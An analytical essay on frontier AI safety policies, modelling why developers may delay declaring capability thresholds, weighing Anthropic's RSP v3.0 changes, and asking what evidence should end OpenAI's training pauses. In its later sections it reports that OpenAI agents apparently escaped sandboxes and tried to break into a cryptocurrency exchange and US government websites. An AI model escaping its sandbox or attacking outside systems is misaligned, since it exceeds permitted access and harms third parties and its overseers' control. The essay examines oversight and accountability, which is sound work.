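The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a developer loses K units by declaring a crossing. If it stays silent about a real crossing, it has a probability d of being found out, and then loses F units. Write p for its own probability that the model has crossed. A developer that considers only these losses will declare a crossing when

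p × d × F > K, which rearranges to p > K / (d × F)

The table shows the result when F is 50.

| Cost of declaring a crossing | Declares above this probability if d is 1 in 5 | Declares above this probability if d is 4 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 12 | Never | 30% |

A stricter consequence can therefore make a policy less cautious in practice. A developer that also cares about the harm would declare a threshold crossed sooner, but the stricter consequence would still give it a reason to delay. Staff can cause this delay without lying, by resolving ambiguous results in the developer's favor, and the research threshold left plenty of room for that.

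Anthropic's main argument concerned competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, summarises it as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others don't, less careful developers may take the lead, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

In the review board example, this argument raises the action threshold. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of releasing a model that causes the same harm if the board holds a dangerous one. Holding the dangerous model has an expected loss of 91 units, 1 from the delay and 90 from the rival, while releasing it still loses 100. C_M, the added loss from a miss, falls from 99 to 9, and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If holding a model also loses 2 units' worth of safety research, the threshold rises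 to 30%.

Developers can each reason correctly in this way and still produce a bad result together. At a 5% probability of danger, a developer that releases has an expected loss of 5 units. If it alone holds, it expects to lose 5.5, counting only the delay and the rival's release, so each developer releases. If they all held, each would lose only 1 unit. An agreement or law binding them all would restore the lower threshold, which is why Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should press harder for regulation.

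Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, so the precaution taken for Opus 4 has become a minimum. Protection against theft by states is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones.

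Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. It would have less effect if Anthropic reported that the risk was too high but justified deployment anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

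Yet Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The earlier policy also had an escape clause, which at first covered extreme emergencies and later covered any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in place and relied on this clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

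Their defence is persuasive about the old promise, but the incentive they describe remains. The 90% in the example is the developer's own estimate of what rivals will do, and the developer wants to release. Version 3.0 partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to approve any report that relies on such a comparison with rivals.

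### What ends a precaution, and who can check?

It is hard to judge how cautious a burden of proof is until someone states what would meet it. Anthropic may remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4 if it concludes that the model is below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. As models become more capable, that conclusion becomes harder to reach, and a temporary precaution can easily become permanent. That is tolerable for a narrow filter, but a permanent pause would mean giving up much more.

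OpenAI ended its holds based on evidence about the safeguards, which it can obtain even while the models grow more dangerous. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. The separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks during development matters more, because a developer could specify a good standard long before meeting it. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

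The September pause had clearer conditions than most, but OpenAI published no pass mark for the promised attempts to break the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. A developer could announce that it will resume after, say, 300 independent escape attempts all fail, which would support 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts succeed. A new type of attack could still work, but critics would know what the company had promised to show.

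Outsiders can already compare the commitments in the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Checking whether a company followed its policy requires access to its records. OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) for its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers models that the company has deployed, mostly to the public, whereas both sandbox escapes happened during training or testing.

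Transluce, an independent research organisation, found some evidence without such access. It reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either report when the pause began. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Transluce and three other assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

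Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required outside review only when a report on a highly capable model was significantly redacted. Version 3.2, in effect since April 2026, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and requires the Trust to approve the reviewer. Outside review matters most when a developer would lose a lot by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In the earlier table, raising the chance of discovery from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5 affects the developer's decision as much as cutting the loss from declaring to a quarter of its original size.
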